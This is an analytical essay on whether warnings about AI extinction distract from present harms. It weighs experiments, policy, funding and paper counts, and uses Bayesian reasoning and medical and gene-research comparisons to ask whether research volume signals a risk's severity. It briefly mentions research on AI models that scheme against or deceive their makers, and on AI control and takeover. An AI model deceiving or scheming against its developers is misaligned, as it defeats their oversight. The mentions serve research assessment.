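The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

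Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed their ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
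| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger repeat. The same headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale, so participants evidently took them in. Every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

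This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss discrimination or job losses. But the ratings let people express more concern about one harm without expressing less about another. Someone might rate job losses 9 out of 10 both before and after reading about extinction, yet use her only letter to a politician to ask for rules on superintelligence. Some participants also ranked outcomes by impact, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings, not the rankings, to test for distraction. Participants also read only five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage.

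People differ widely on how much these experiments show. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes them to show that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, accepts the result for individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. This last reading is the most defensible, because the experiments didn't measure any of those effects.

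Warnings about extinction may not be a very good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think campaigns centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they know the subject but also have a professional interest in the result. If they are right, warnings about extinction are less likely to crowd out other concerns.

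#### What lawmakers and the public did in 2023

Experiments can't show what happened to laws and public debate after talk of extinction spread in spring 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) ask whether each supposed effect of this talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms. They find the distraction argument largely unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this rise than excitement about all-powerful machines, which critics could blame, and it would explain the fear as well.

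Swoboda and colleagues accept that work on loss of control could take some attention from other harms. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they aren't neutral. They also rely on an analysis from late 2023 that used five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, followers on Twitter (now X), grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

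Government policies mostly suggest that work on loss of control has not displaced work on other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources and lawmakers' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Swoboda and colleagues add that California's governor later signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But three of the four sessions on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 were on subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias. None of this shows what the order or the summit would have covered if nobody had been talking about extinction.

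Google searches for researchers and organisations concerned with present harms mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. In a statistical model, when search interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was about 0.3 standard deviations lower and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League was about 0.3 higher. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because a famous researcher's resignation or a new product could easily prompt both.

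Several critics of the extinction debate also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. But journalists writing about extinction needed someone to quote on the other side, so a critic could become better known for calling extinction a distraction without anyone thinking more about surveillance.

The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest of the five. Concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. According to Santosh Harish, a specialist in air pollution, rich countries turned to climate change after getting air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. That shows two concerns can coexist, but pollution might have fallen faster if climate change hadn't competed for attention, and AI may be different.

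Since then, rules against present harms have weakened for reasons mostly unrelated to extinction. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a wave of deregulation in 2025, when the Trump administration promised to cut red tape to win the AI race and the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI Act. The National Law Review reported that the European delay took effect in July 2026. If lawmakers are neglecting discrimination, their wish for faster growth is probably a bigger cause than their fear of superintelligence.

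There is fairly good evidence that stories about extinction don't reduce individuals' concern about present harms. The evidence on lawmakers is weaker, but it gives little support to the idea that talk of extinction pushed present harms off their agenda.

### Money

In the 2023 analysis, grants to groups that study AI's present harms mostly went up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023, after talk of extinction had spread, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation gave the same institute $1 million over two years in 2021, but the analysis lists no new grant from it in 2023.

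In November 2023, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, but gave no timetable. Coefficient Giving has given a similar amount to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. So work on present harms did not obviously lack rich supporters.

These figures make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but they cover only three organisations and two foundations. Grant decisions can take many months, so a change of priorities in the spring might not have affected grants until the following year. A bigger problem is that grants from foundations that would never have paid for research on loss of control can't show whether it takes money from other work. A better test would track donors who support both kinds of work, or ask AI safety donors what they would have funded instead. Some of them might otherwise have given to global health rather than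 to work on discrimination.

Companies could also move money between the two. Calo wrote in 2023 that investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff. But companies that cut those jobs didn't necessarily spend the savings on loss of control. Safety staff of every kind appear to be a small fraction of AI companies' employees, so the savings seem more likely to have gone to product development. Nobody outside the companies can check this without seeing their budgets, and there is too little published evidence on spending to show whether work on loss of control has taken money from work on other harms.

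### Researchers' time

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI safety researchers overlook two present harms, addiction and deskilling, which means losing an ability by leaving the work to AI. In one study they cite, doctors who had become used to AI assistance performed colonoscopies less well without it. In another, which followed nearly 1,000 people using ChatGPT for four weeks, those who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that many studies of this kind can't separate the effects of AI from problems people already had.

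The study measured effort by searching for keywords in the technical documents that seven AI developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025, and in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, which the study defines broadly enough to include hate speech and factual errors. Ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two were about addiction and none was about deskilling. The search would have to have missed hundreds of papers on these harms for the imbalance to change much.

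Loss of control doesn't appear to be what took the effort. The most studied areas in their count were factual errors and misinformation, followed by discrimination and hate speech, and these are present harms too. Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't count papers on loss of control, so they can't say how deskilling compares with it. They suggest five reasons for the present division of work:

- **Regulation:** companies give priority to harms that could get them fined or sued.
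- **Commercial incentives:** users want a chatbot that is accurate and inoffensive, while encouraging people to use it less would reduce revenue.
- **Ease of identification:** a violent image is visible in a single answer, but dependence develops over many conversations.
- **Easy progress:** researchers need to publish, and harms with ready-made test data bring quicker results.
- **Industry influence on universities:** companies have most of the computing power and hire much of the talent, so academics tend to study what companies study.

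Fear of extinction isn't on the list. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that the list is based largely on their own perception and that others still need to test it. But all five reasons could lead companies to ignore addiction even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence or loss of control.

#### What the two literatures share

Much AI safety research is also useful against present harms. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a medical system misread a scan. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included work on whether an AI system would accept correction or change its own code. The search used terms such as "robust", which favours the largest group. It also stopped in November 2023 and left out forum posts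 and most preprints, where more of the writing on loss of control appears.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics, the field that concentrates on fairness, accountability and harm to particular groups. The table lists some problems that appear in both literatures and some that appear almost entirely in one.

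| Problem | In AI ethics papers | In AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations for people affected by automated decisions | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Flawed tests and benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Learning human values | Whose values a system should follow | How to train a system to follow them |
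| Facial recognition, environmental inequity, no way to appeal automated decisions | Studied | Almost absent |
| Tampering with rewards, collusion between AI systems, self-improving AI | Almost absent | Studied |

Safety research doesn't necessarily take effort from present harms when both fields share a problem. A tool that reveals why a model gave an answer could help catch a deceptive system or show why a bank's model keeps rejecting applicants from one neighbourhood. But the applicants also need a way to appeal, and safety researchers hardly study that. The overlap is therefore a much stronger answer to the charge of diverted effort when a harm calls for technical tools than when it calls for legal remedies.

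Most AI safety and AI ethics papers don't discuss any rivalry between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, checked some of the scores by hand, and classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. Only 32 papers (1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers) rejected the other field's framing outright, so the public quarrel makes the conflict look more common in either field's papers than it is.

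#### How much time there is to take

The small number of papers on loss of control also limits how much time they could have taken from other subjects at the main conferences. The three-conference count of safety papers includes 48 on AI control, scheming and deception, or model organisms since 2019. *Whose Safety?* counted 1,213 ethics papers at ten conferences in 2025 alone. If all 48 had been about ethics instead, they would have equaled about 4% of that 2025 total. The 696 papers on control problems in the broad sense took much more time, and neither set includes preprints or forum posts.

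Researchers in the two fields also seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. This suggests that loss of control isn't drawing many established researchers away from ethics. However, about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so many people may be able to work on either.

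It is harder to tell what newcomers would otherwise have done. A student who joins a safety training programme might instead have studied discrimination, built recommendation systems or become a doctor, and work on present harms from AI would lose someone only in the first case. Counting papers can't show which case applies. Programmes such as MATS could ask applicants what they would do if turned down, then check a year later what the rejected ones were working on.

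## When the amount of research is evidence of severity

People argue from the amount of research to the size of a danger in both directions. Some think a problem must be serious because many experts work on it, and others think it can't be serious because few do. Both arguments depend on premises that usually go unstated. The first runs roughly like this:

1. Many experts work on the problem.
2. Experts choose their subjects mainly by how severe they think each problem is.
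3. Each expert has judged the severity independently.
4. Experts are usually right about severity.
5. So the problem is severe.

The second needs different premises:

1. Few experts work on the problem.
2. Most experts have thought about it.
3. Anyone who found it severe would have started working on it.
4. Experts would have noticed if it were severe.
5. So the problem isn't severe.

A researcher may choose a subject because others neglect it, because it is easy or because someone pays for it. This weakens the second premise of the first argument and the third premise of the second, but one argument can fail while the other works. Suppose anyone who wants to study a danger can easily get a grant, whether or not they are worried about it. Many people studying it would then be weak evidence of worry, but if hardly anyone studied it, that would be good evidence that hardly anyone was worried.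 If studying the danger paid nothing and damaged people's careers, many people studying it would be good evidence that they were worried, while a small number would reveal little about how worried researchers were in general.

### Putting numbers on the inference

"Must" and "can't" are also too strong, because evidence of this kind only makes a conclusion more or less probable. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds you should give the claim after the observation are the odds you gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

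Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a problem is severe, which is odds of 1 to 4. You then learn that it gets a large share of research. If a severe problem would get such a share with probability 0.6 and a mild one with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 4, so your estimate should rise to 60%. But if mild problems often get a large share because they are well funded or easy to study, say with probability 0.4, the ratio is only 1.5 and your estimate should rise to about 27%.

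| Situation | Chance of a large share if severe | Chance if not severe | Belief after seeing a large share | Belief after seeing a small share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mostly follows severity | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 10% |
| Funding or ease often produces a large share anyway | 0.6 | 0.4 | 27% | 14% |
| Anyone can get a grant for it | 0.95 | 0.6 | 28% | 3% |
| Working on it damages careers | 0.2 | 0.02 | 71% | 17% |

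In the first two rows, the research share is equally likely if the problem is severe, yet the two rows justify very different conclusions. To use the share as evidence, you also have to estimate how much research there would be if the danger were slight, and people who quote the number of safety papers seldom try to make that estimate.

How well the amount of AI safety research indicates concern probably varies by subject. Research on models that scheme against their makers has fewer obvious commercial uses than alignment training, so a paper on scheming may be better evidence of concern, though still not strong evidence.

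### Ten researchers and one judgement

The number of researchers is most misleading when their judgements aren't independent. Suppose an expert who has examined a problem is twice as likely to work on it if it is severe as if it isn't. If you thought there was a 20% chance that the problem was severe, learning that one such expert works on it should raise that to 33%. Ten experts who judged independently would raise it to 99.6%, because their combined likelihood ratio is 2^10, or 1,024. But if one funder examined the problem and the ten took jobs because the funder was paying, only one judgement was made, and the probability should still be about 33%.

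Most real cases are between these two. If n people estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is about as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two. Adding people who have read the same books and talked to the same colleagues soon stops making the average much more reliable.

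The people most likely to choose AI safety problems based on perceived severity are also the most likely to have influenced one another, because they share a few funders and training programmes. Researchers outside that community depend less on its funders, but their choice of subject is weaker evidence that they are worried.

#### How a cascade starts

People can reach the same judgement even if nobody pays them to agree. Suppose 100 researchers decide, one after another, whether to work on a possible danger. Each starts undecided and has some private evidence, which supports the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not why.

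The first researcher has evidence that the danger is serious, so she joins. The second has similar evidence and joins too. The third has evidence that the danger is slight, but he can infer that the first two had evidence that it is serious. Their evidence outweighs his two to one, so he reasonably joins them. The fourth researcher can't infer his evidence from his choice, because he would have joined either way. That leaves her in the same position he was in, and the same is true of everyone after her, up to the hundredth. Economists call this an information cascade. People reasonably copy those before them whatever their own evidence shows, so later choices add no information.

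Together, the 100 choices are equivalent to two pieces of private evidence, which should raise a 50% belief to 80%. An observer who treated them as 100 separate judgements would be practically certain, although a cascade in this example is wrong about one time in five. Unanimity should make the observer suspicious, because if all 100 had followed their own evidence, about a third would have chosen not to work on the danger even if it was severe.

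AI safety isn't a pure information cascade, because researchers can read each other's arguments and they disagree publicly about how likely an AI takeover is. But a count of researchers doesn't distinguish students who checked the arguments from those who relied on other people's judgment.

Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in the example can work out that the consensus depends on two people's evidence, so one convincing public result could change most of the later researchers' minds. A field in which each person had judged separately would change more slowly.

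### Why a sensible community backs unlikely ideas

Even perfectly independent experts shouldn't all work on whatever they think most probable. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in the 1770s, but by 1804 it had been abandoned. If everyone works only on the leading theory and it is wrong, nobody will have developed the alternative.

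Philosophers call the question of how scientists should spread themselves over rival approaches the division of cognitive labour. Suppose a problem has two possible solutions, of which exactly one will work. Everyone agrees that A has a 70% chance of being the right one and B a 30% chance. Each person working on the right approach has a 5% chance of solving the problem. The best division depends on how many people there are:

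| Researchers | Best number on A | Best number on B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| 100 | 58 | 42 | 42% |

With 100 people, the best division between A and B gives a 93% chance of success, compared with 70% if everyone works on A. B's share rises from zero to 42% as the community grows, although everyone's opinion of B stays the same. An outsider watching this might think that scientists were losing confidence in A.

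But scientists choose for themselves, and we might expect a scientist who thinks A is more likely to be right to work on it. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains how rewards can change this. Whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, however close the others were. Strevens treats this rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. In the example, if 99 people are working on A, the hundredth has about a 0.7% chance of getting the credit by joining them and a 1.5% chance by working alone on B, so she roughly doubles her chance by choosing B, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

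Real communities may not divide their work so well. In these models, scientists know how many people are working on each approach and how likely it is to succeed. Michael Weisberg, whose research is described in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening these two assumptions makes the models behave very differently. They conclude that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division. Their objection doesn't justify inferring probabilities from research shares, though, because if scientists divide their work badly, the shares are an even poorer guide to what they believe.

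The models describe competing approaches to the same discovery, so they apply more directly to choosing between methods within AI safety than to choosing between dangers. For example, researchers may put a lot of work into interpretability because it is a useful second approach, without thinking it will probably succeed.

### A test in medicine

Nobody can yet measure how severe the risk from advanced AI is, but there are good estimates of the harm diseases cause. Researchers usually measure it in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), the years of healthy life people lose to illness, disability and early death. If the amount of research indicates severity in any field, it should do so in medicine, where the harm is visible and the US Congress has repeatedly asked whether research money follows it.

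Gross, Anderson and Powe carried out the first well-known test in 1999, using 29 conditions and the 1996 budget of the NIH, America's main funder of medical research. The number of people with a disease had no clear relation to its funding. DALYs predicted funding best, explaining 39% of the variation. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than their DALYs would predict, while peptic ulcers and the lung disease COPD received less.

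*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the test with the 2006 budget, after a report to Congress had recommended paying more attention to how much harm diseases do. The match between funding and harm had become slightly worse. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to 46 diseases. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* and *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) reported broadly similar or lower figures.

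| Study | Conditions | Year of funding | Variation in funding that DALYs explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, Anderson and Powe | 29 | 1996 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 | 2006 | 33% |
| *Exploring static and dynamic relationships* | 38 | 2017 | 31% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 46 | 2019 | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian | 26, without HIV/AIDS | 1996 to 2019 | 13% on average |

Carter and Gevorkian's figure is probably lower partly because they compared plain percentages. Gillum and Ballreich and their colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very large budgets. When Carter and Gevorkian included HIV/AIDS, which has a huge budget and a small American death toll, the relationship almost disappeared.

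Funding matches severity more closely when harm is measured in other ways. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013), in *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*, found that funding was strongly related to deaths and hospital admissions. *The Allocation of Publicly-Funded Biomedical Research*, an economics working paper, reports a very strong relation between public research spending and years of life lost before age 65. So medical research does take some account of severity, but anyone inferring severity from funding would first have to know which kind of harm the funders cared about.

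#### The likelihood ratio in practice

Gillum and colleagues' table allows a rough estimate of a real likelihood ratio. Five of the ten conditions with the most DALYs were also among the ten with the most funding, as were five of the other 19 conditions. A condition in the top ten for harm was therefore about 1.9 times as likely as any other to be in the top ten for funding. That ratio would raise a 20% belief that a condition was severe to about 32%, much closer to the weak example above (27%) than to the strong one (60%).

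Comparing the top 14 conditions for harm and funding gives almost the same ratio, but none of the five conditions with the most DALYs (depression, injuries, ischaemic heart disease, COPD and alcohol abuse) was among the five best funded. Funding helped somewhat to distinguish serious conditions from minor ones, but not to identify the worst.

Part of the mismatch may be reasonable. HIV/AIDS would do far more harm in America without the drugs that research produced, so its toll there is small partly because its research budget is large. It also kills many people in other countries, and Carter and Gevorkian point out that HIV research led to better treatments for hepatitis C. However, Gillum and colleagues found no better match between funding and harm when they used worldwide harm or forecasts of future harm.

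The same difficulty would affect AI. If research on loss of control worked, an observer twenty years later might see a large budget, no catastrophe and no apparent reason for the spending.

#### Whether money moves when the danger does

A problem's share of research could still be useful evidence if it rose when the problem got worse. In medicine, Ballreich and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with a correlation of only 0.08 between changes in a disease's burden from 2008 to 2019 and changes in its funding.

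| Disease | Change in its share of American DALYs | Change in NIH funding, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use disorders | +58% | +25% |
| Diabetes | +9% | −21% |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | +4% | +352% |
| Lung cancer | −7% | +93% |
| HIV/AIDS | −40% | −19% |

A disease's funding in 2008 was the best predictor of its funding in 2019, explaining 88% of the variation. Once Ballreich and colleagues took the earlier funding into account, the disease's burden added nothing statistically significant. They doubt that differences in tractability explain why some diseases get more or less money than their burden would suggest, because the chances of a breakthrough would have had to stay in the same proportions across many diseases for all that time. They think it more likely that officials and scientists who have built careers around particular diseases argue for keeping the money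 there.

The increase for Alzheimer's was a political decision. Carter and Gevorkian report that the government set aside a large sum for it in 2016, and that some researchers then mentioned Alzheimer's in grant proposals that had little to do with the disease. A count of those proposals would have shown a surge of interest in Alzheimer's, partly because of this relabeling. AI researchers could just as easily add the word "safety" to an abstract.

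The division of papers among diseases has been as slow to change as that of grants. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, used a language model to match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 to 16 groups of diseases. The gap between research and harm halved by 2019, almost entirely because infectious diseases had become less harmful. Each disease's share of papers had hardly moved. When they held the division of research fixed at its 1999 level and let only the diseases change, the gap narrowed by almost exactly the same amount. Allowing research up to ten years to catch up made no difference.

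Research may track severity more closely in AI safety than in medicine, because the field is young and many of its funders explicitly try to do as much good as possible. But severity is also harder to judge in AI safety, since nobody can count the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. We therefore can't take a likelihood ratio for AI from the medical results, but they are a reason to doubt anyone who assumes a high one.

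### Why some genes get all the attention

Genes allow a similar test with thousands of cases. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) tries to explain why biologists study some human genes intensively and others hardly at all. The paper uses two signs that a gene matters: whether people tolerate mutations that disable it, and whether genome-wide surveys have linked it to a disease or another trait.

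The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least studied to show these signs, but they got 13 times as much attention. Someone who judged the genes' importance by the number of papers would be right that the most studied genes mattered more on average, but would greatly overestimate the difference.

Much of the difference came from how easy a gene was to study. Stoeger and colleagues could predict the number of papers about a gene fairly well from 15 properties, such as its length and the amount of its product in tissues. These properties also predicted how much NIH money went to each gene, and adding thousands of known links between genes and diseases improved the prediction only slightly. History also mattered, as the 16% of genes that scientists had reported by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

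Biologists still write mostly about well-known genes, even though they can now test nearly every gene at once, which ought to reveal important ones that nobody has studied. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies that measured which genes become more or less active under different conditions. The studies found changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, most of which were already well known. Similarly, 44% of the genes that an NIH programme had listed as promising targets for treating Alzheimer's had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

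The biologists already had the evidence and still wrote about the familiar genes. This probably did not protect their careers, since Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less popular genes generally receive more citations. For the large surveys themselves, the choice of gene made little difference to citations. Researchers can therefore neglect something important even when they have already found it and would lose nothing by pursuing it, so a small literature is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

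### A century of changing fears

Unlike research money and papers, public concern doesn't go through any kind of review, and Bostrom thinks people distribute it badly. In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he imagined humanity as having "concern capital", chips of fear to place on different threats to civilisation. He thought educated people tend to put most of their chips on one worry at a time. About a hundred years ago it was dysgenics, the supposed deterioration of humanity's hereditary stock. Then came nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, and by 2018 AI was "creeping up".

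This list is one man's impression of a century, not a measurement, but some of the fears on it were much better founded than others. Nuclear war was a real threat, since thousands of warheads existed, while the fear of hereditary decline owed a great deal to prejudice and bad science. Educated people took both seriously, so an observer could not have told from the amount of concern which fear was justified. And if some worry always comes first, AI's move up the list is weaker evidence of serious risk than it looks.

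Bostrom's account also shows why the second argument, which infers little danger from few researchers, would have failed for AI. He told Ford that when he was writing *Superintelligence*, it was hard to have a serious conversation about the subject because people dismissed it as science fiction. Most experts had therefore barely considered the danger, so the lack of research wasn't evidence that they had examined it and found it small. He doubted that so many talented people would have entered the field later if the subject hadn't first become better known, so publicity probably explains part of the growth.

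He also gave two reasons for working less on climate change. Many people were already studying it, and he found it hard to see how a few degrees of warming could cause human extinction. Only the second reason reflects how severe he thought the risk was.

### Better evidence than a research share

Some things researchers do are much stronger evidence of a serious risk than the size of their field, because researchers would be unlikely to do them if the danger were slight.

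#### Opinions from before people joined

An opinion someone held before joining a field can't have come from colleagues there or from a salary that depends on the danger being real. But most people who found the arguments weak went into other work, so it is more useful to look at the opinions of everyone who examined the arguments, including those who didn't join the field.

A funder could create such a group by choosing 200 machine-learning researchers at random, paying them to spend a month on the best arguments from both sides, and recording their estimates of the risk before and after. If most of them became more worried, that would be better evidence than another 200 papers from people who were already worried. The AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers comes closest to this, though many respondents had probably never studied the question.

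#### Choices that cost something

Suppose an engineer at an AI company would speak on a panel about safety with probability 0.5 if she were seriously worried and 0.4 if she weren't. She would resign and give up valuable shares with probability 0.02 if worried and 0.001 if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.25 for speaking and 20 for resigning. Resigning is therefore much stronger evidence that she is worried, even though she would be unlikely to resign if she were.

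A researcher's resignation is only evidence about what she believes. If she left after seeing internal test results, her decision may reflect facts that outsiders don't have, but if she left after reading a popular book, anyone can read the book and judge it. Resignations also make the news, while colleagues who saw the same results and stayed do not. Each colleague's staying is weaker evidence than her leaving, because they had a salary to lose, but there may be hundreds of them.

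The same test applies to people who benefit from sounding worried. If a researcher whose grant depends on AI being dangerous reports that her experiments found less to fear than she expected, her report is good evidence against the danger.

#### Work that moves after a discovery

Medical research usually shifts slowly, but COVID-19 was an exception. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from about 3% of disease research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in 2020 and 2021, while their share of the world's DALYs rose from about 8% to 16%. Scientists from many fields changed subject within months in response to the pandemic. Someone who knew nothing about it could have inferred from that shift that something serious was happening.

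*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early work on the disease ignored genes flagged in new surveys unless biologists had already studied them heavily for other reasons. The sudden move towards COVID-19 research was good evidence that the disease mattered, but the amount of attention each gene received was poor evidence of its importance.

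A sudden increase in research is evidence of severity only if new facts came first and nothing else explains the increase. Alzheimer's research surged after a vote to increase its funding, though the disease's share of the harm had changed little. Anthropic moved engineers to security work after the incidents of July 2026, so new facts did come first, but there was also outside pressure. The evidence would be stronger if researchers with no stake in AI safety read a new result on deceptive models, reproduced it and then dropped their own projects to work on the problem.

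Research effort should also fall when evidence suggests the risk is smaller. If increasingly thorough tests kept failing to find models that deceive their makers, some deception researchers ought to move to other subjects. If their number kept growing anyway, an outsider would have good reason to think they were staying for money or out of habit.
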